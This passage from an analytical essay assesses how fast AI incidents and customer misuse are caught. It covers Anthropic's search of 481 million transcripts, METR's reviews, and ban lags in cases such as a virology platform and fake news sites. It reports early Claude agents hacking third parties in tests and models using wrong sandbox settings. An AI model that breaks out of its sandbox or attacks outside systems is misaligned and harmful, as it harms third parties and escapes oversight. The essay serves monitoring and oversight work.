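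Anthropic's later search of 481 million transcripts looked for public addresses and found all four incidents again, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). This is encouraging, but four known cases make a small test. A search with a recall of only 47% would still find all four about 5% of the time. All four incidents also came from one partner's tests with the same fault, so a search could find all of them and still miss an intrusion that happened differently.

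Rescans can also find weaknesses before they cause harm. Anthropic ran monitors over its recent internal evaluations of unreleased models and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several wrong settings that models had used, but none had led to a break-in elsewhere. It would be useful to count such near misses alongside the lag figures, because near misses are more common than disasters and would show a trend sooner.

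#### METR's review

Anthropic has also asked METR to investigate the four incidents. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, the first agreement runs for eight weeks and the two sides can extend it. METR gets access to transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

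Those are good terms for finding what Anthropic missed, provided METR itself chooses which transcripts to examine. If it searched a random sample of the 481 million without knowing where the four incidents were, its results would be close to those of an independent second detector. If it mainly studies the seven known runs, it can explain why they happened but can't tell how many others there are.

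METR published a different review on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August Risk Report using only the report itself. They call their review relatively lightweight, and they had none of the broader access that Anthropic has since promised to evaluators, so it can't be used to check for missed incidents.

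METR (2026), which also runs risky tests, wrote at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update. Given Anthropic's experience, the details to look for in that update are which tests the scan covered, how METR compiled that list and whether the scan could find a known case.

### How long misuse by customers lasts

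Misuse by customers should be easier to time than misbehavior by agents. The company has each account's history, so once investigators understand a case, they can find the first request that broke the rules. But the published record is very sparse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, almost never gives both the start of the misuse and the date of the ban. The table shows the cases with the most information about timing.

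| Case | Times given | Times missing |
|---|---|---|
| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | Operators registered the sites over ten weeks in mid-2025; signs of coordination on 11 September 2025 | Ban |
| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group | Used one stolen access key for roughly three weeks | Detection, ban |
| Hacktivist attacking European political parties | Worked for a month on stolen keys in spring 2026 | Detection, ban |
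| Freelancers building software for attack drones | Began in mid-May 2026 | Detection, ban |
| Platform giving virologists hidden access to Claude | First reported block and bans both in May 2026 | First use |
| Network of fake dating apps | Reached at least 25,000 people in two weeks of April 2026 | Start, ban |
| Commercial surveillance of social media users | Ban in June 2026 | Start, detection |

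The report also describes the suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 as a forerunner of several newer operations, but gives no dates for the campaign.

The period the report covers puts some limits on the lag. If Anthropic banned the drone developers by the end of August, they had at most about three and a half months before the ban. If it disrupted the fake news network no earlier than December, at least 81 days passed between the signs of coordination on 11 September and the ban. Even this is uncertain, because the sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other that day, so 11 September may be the date of the evidence and not the date anyone at Anthropic noticed it.

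Anthropic says it disrupted that network early, meaning before the sites had built a real audience, though they had already published at least 8,913 articles. Measuring earliness by the harm done is reasonable for propaganda that nobody reads, but less reassuring for break-ins, which can be over in hours. One ShinyHunters operator went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another attacker tried the same technique on roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Compared with that, three weeks on a stolen key is a very long time, and the attackers used that key against further organisations.

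These cases don't show the typical lag, because Anthropic chose them for being notable or new, and they are a tiny fraction of the 11.4 million accounts it banned in the first half of 2026. For each kind of misuse, the median lag and the lag for the slowest tenth of cases, calculated over all confirmed cases, would be far more informative than more case studies. Anthropic could publish these figures without helping attackers much, although it might reasonably withhold them for the categories with the longest lags.

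The report gives some idea of what Anthropic's own systems miss. Of the nine influence operations it describes, Anthropic found seven through its own detection and investigations and two through outside tips, one from researchers who track the Russian Wagner Group and one from OpenAI. The two sources can't be compared as detectors without knowing their overlap, and Anthropic doesn't say how often outsiders told it about an operation it had already found. Two new cases would be a good result if outsiders had also reported 20 that Anthropic already knew about, but if they had reported none, its own search may be missing a great deal.

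A retrospective sweep can also partly show what routine checks missed. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial states' institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for harm. To estimate recall from this, Anthropic would also need the number of worrying efforts that its routine checks had already flagged.

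The virology platform shows why the date of a ban can be a poor end point for measuring lag. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Anthropic investigated and banned all the associated accounts by the end of the month, so the time from block to ban was at most 30 days. The operator returned within days and was using subscriptions under new identities within weeks. Meanwhile, the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners whose arrangements left Anthropic with no data to search. Anthropic was still banning accounts from this group when it published the report in September.
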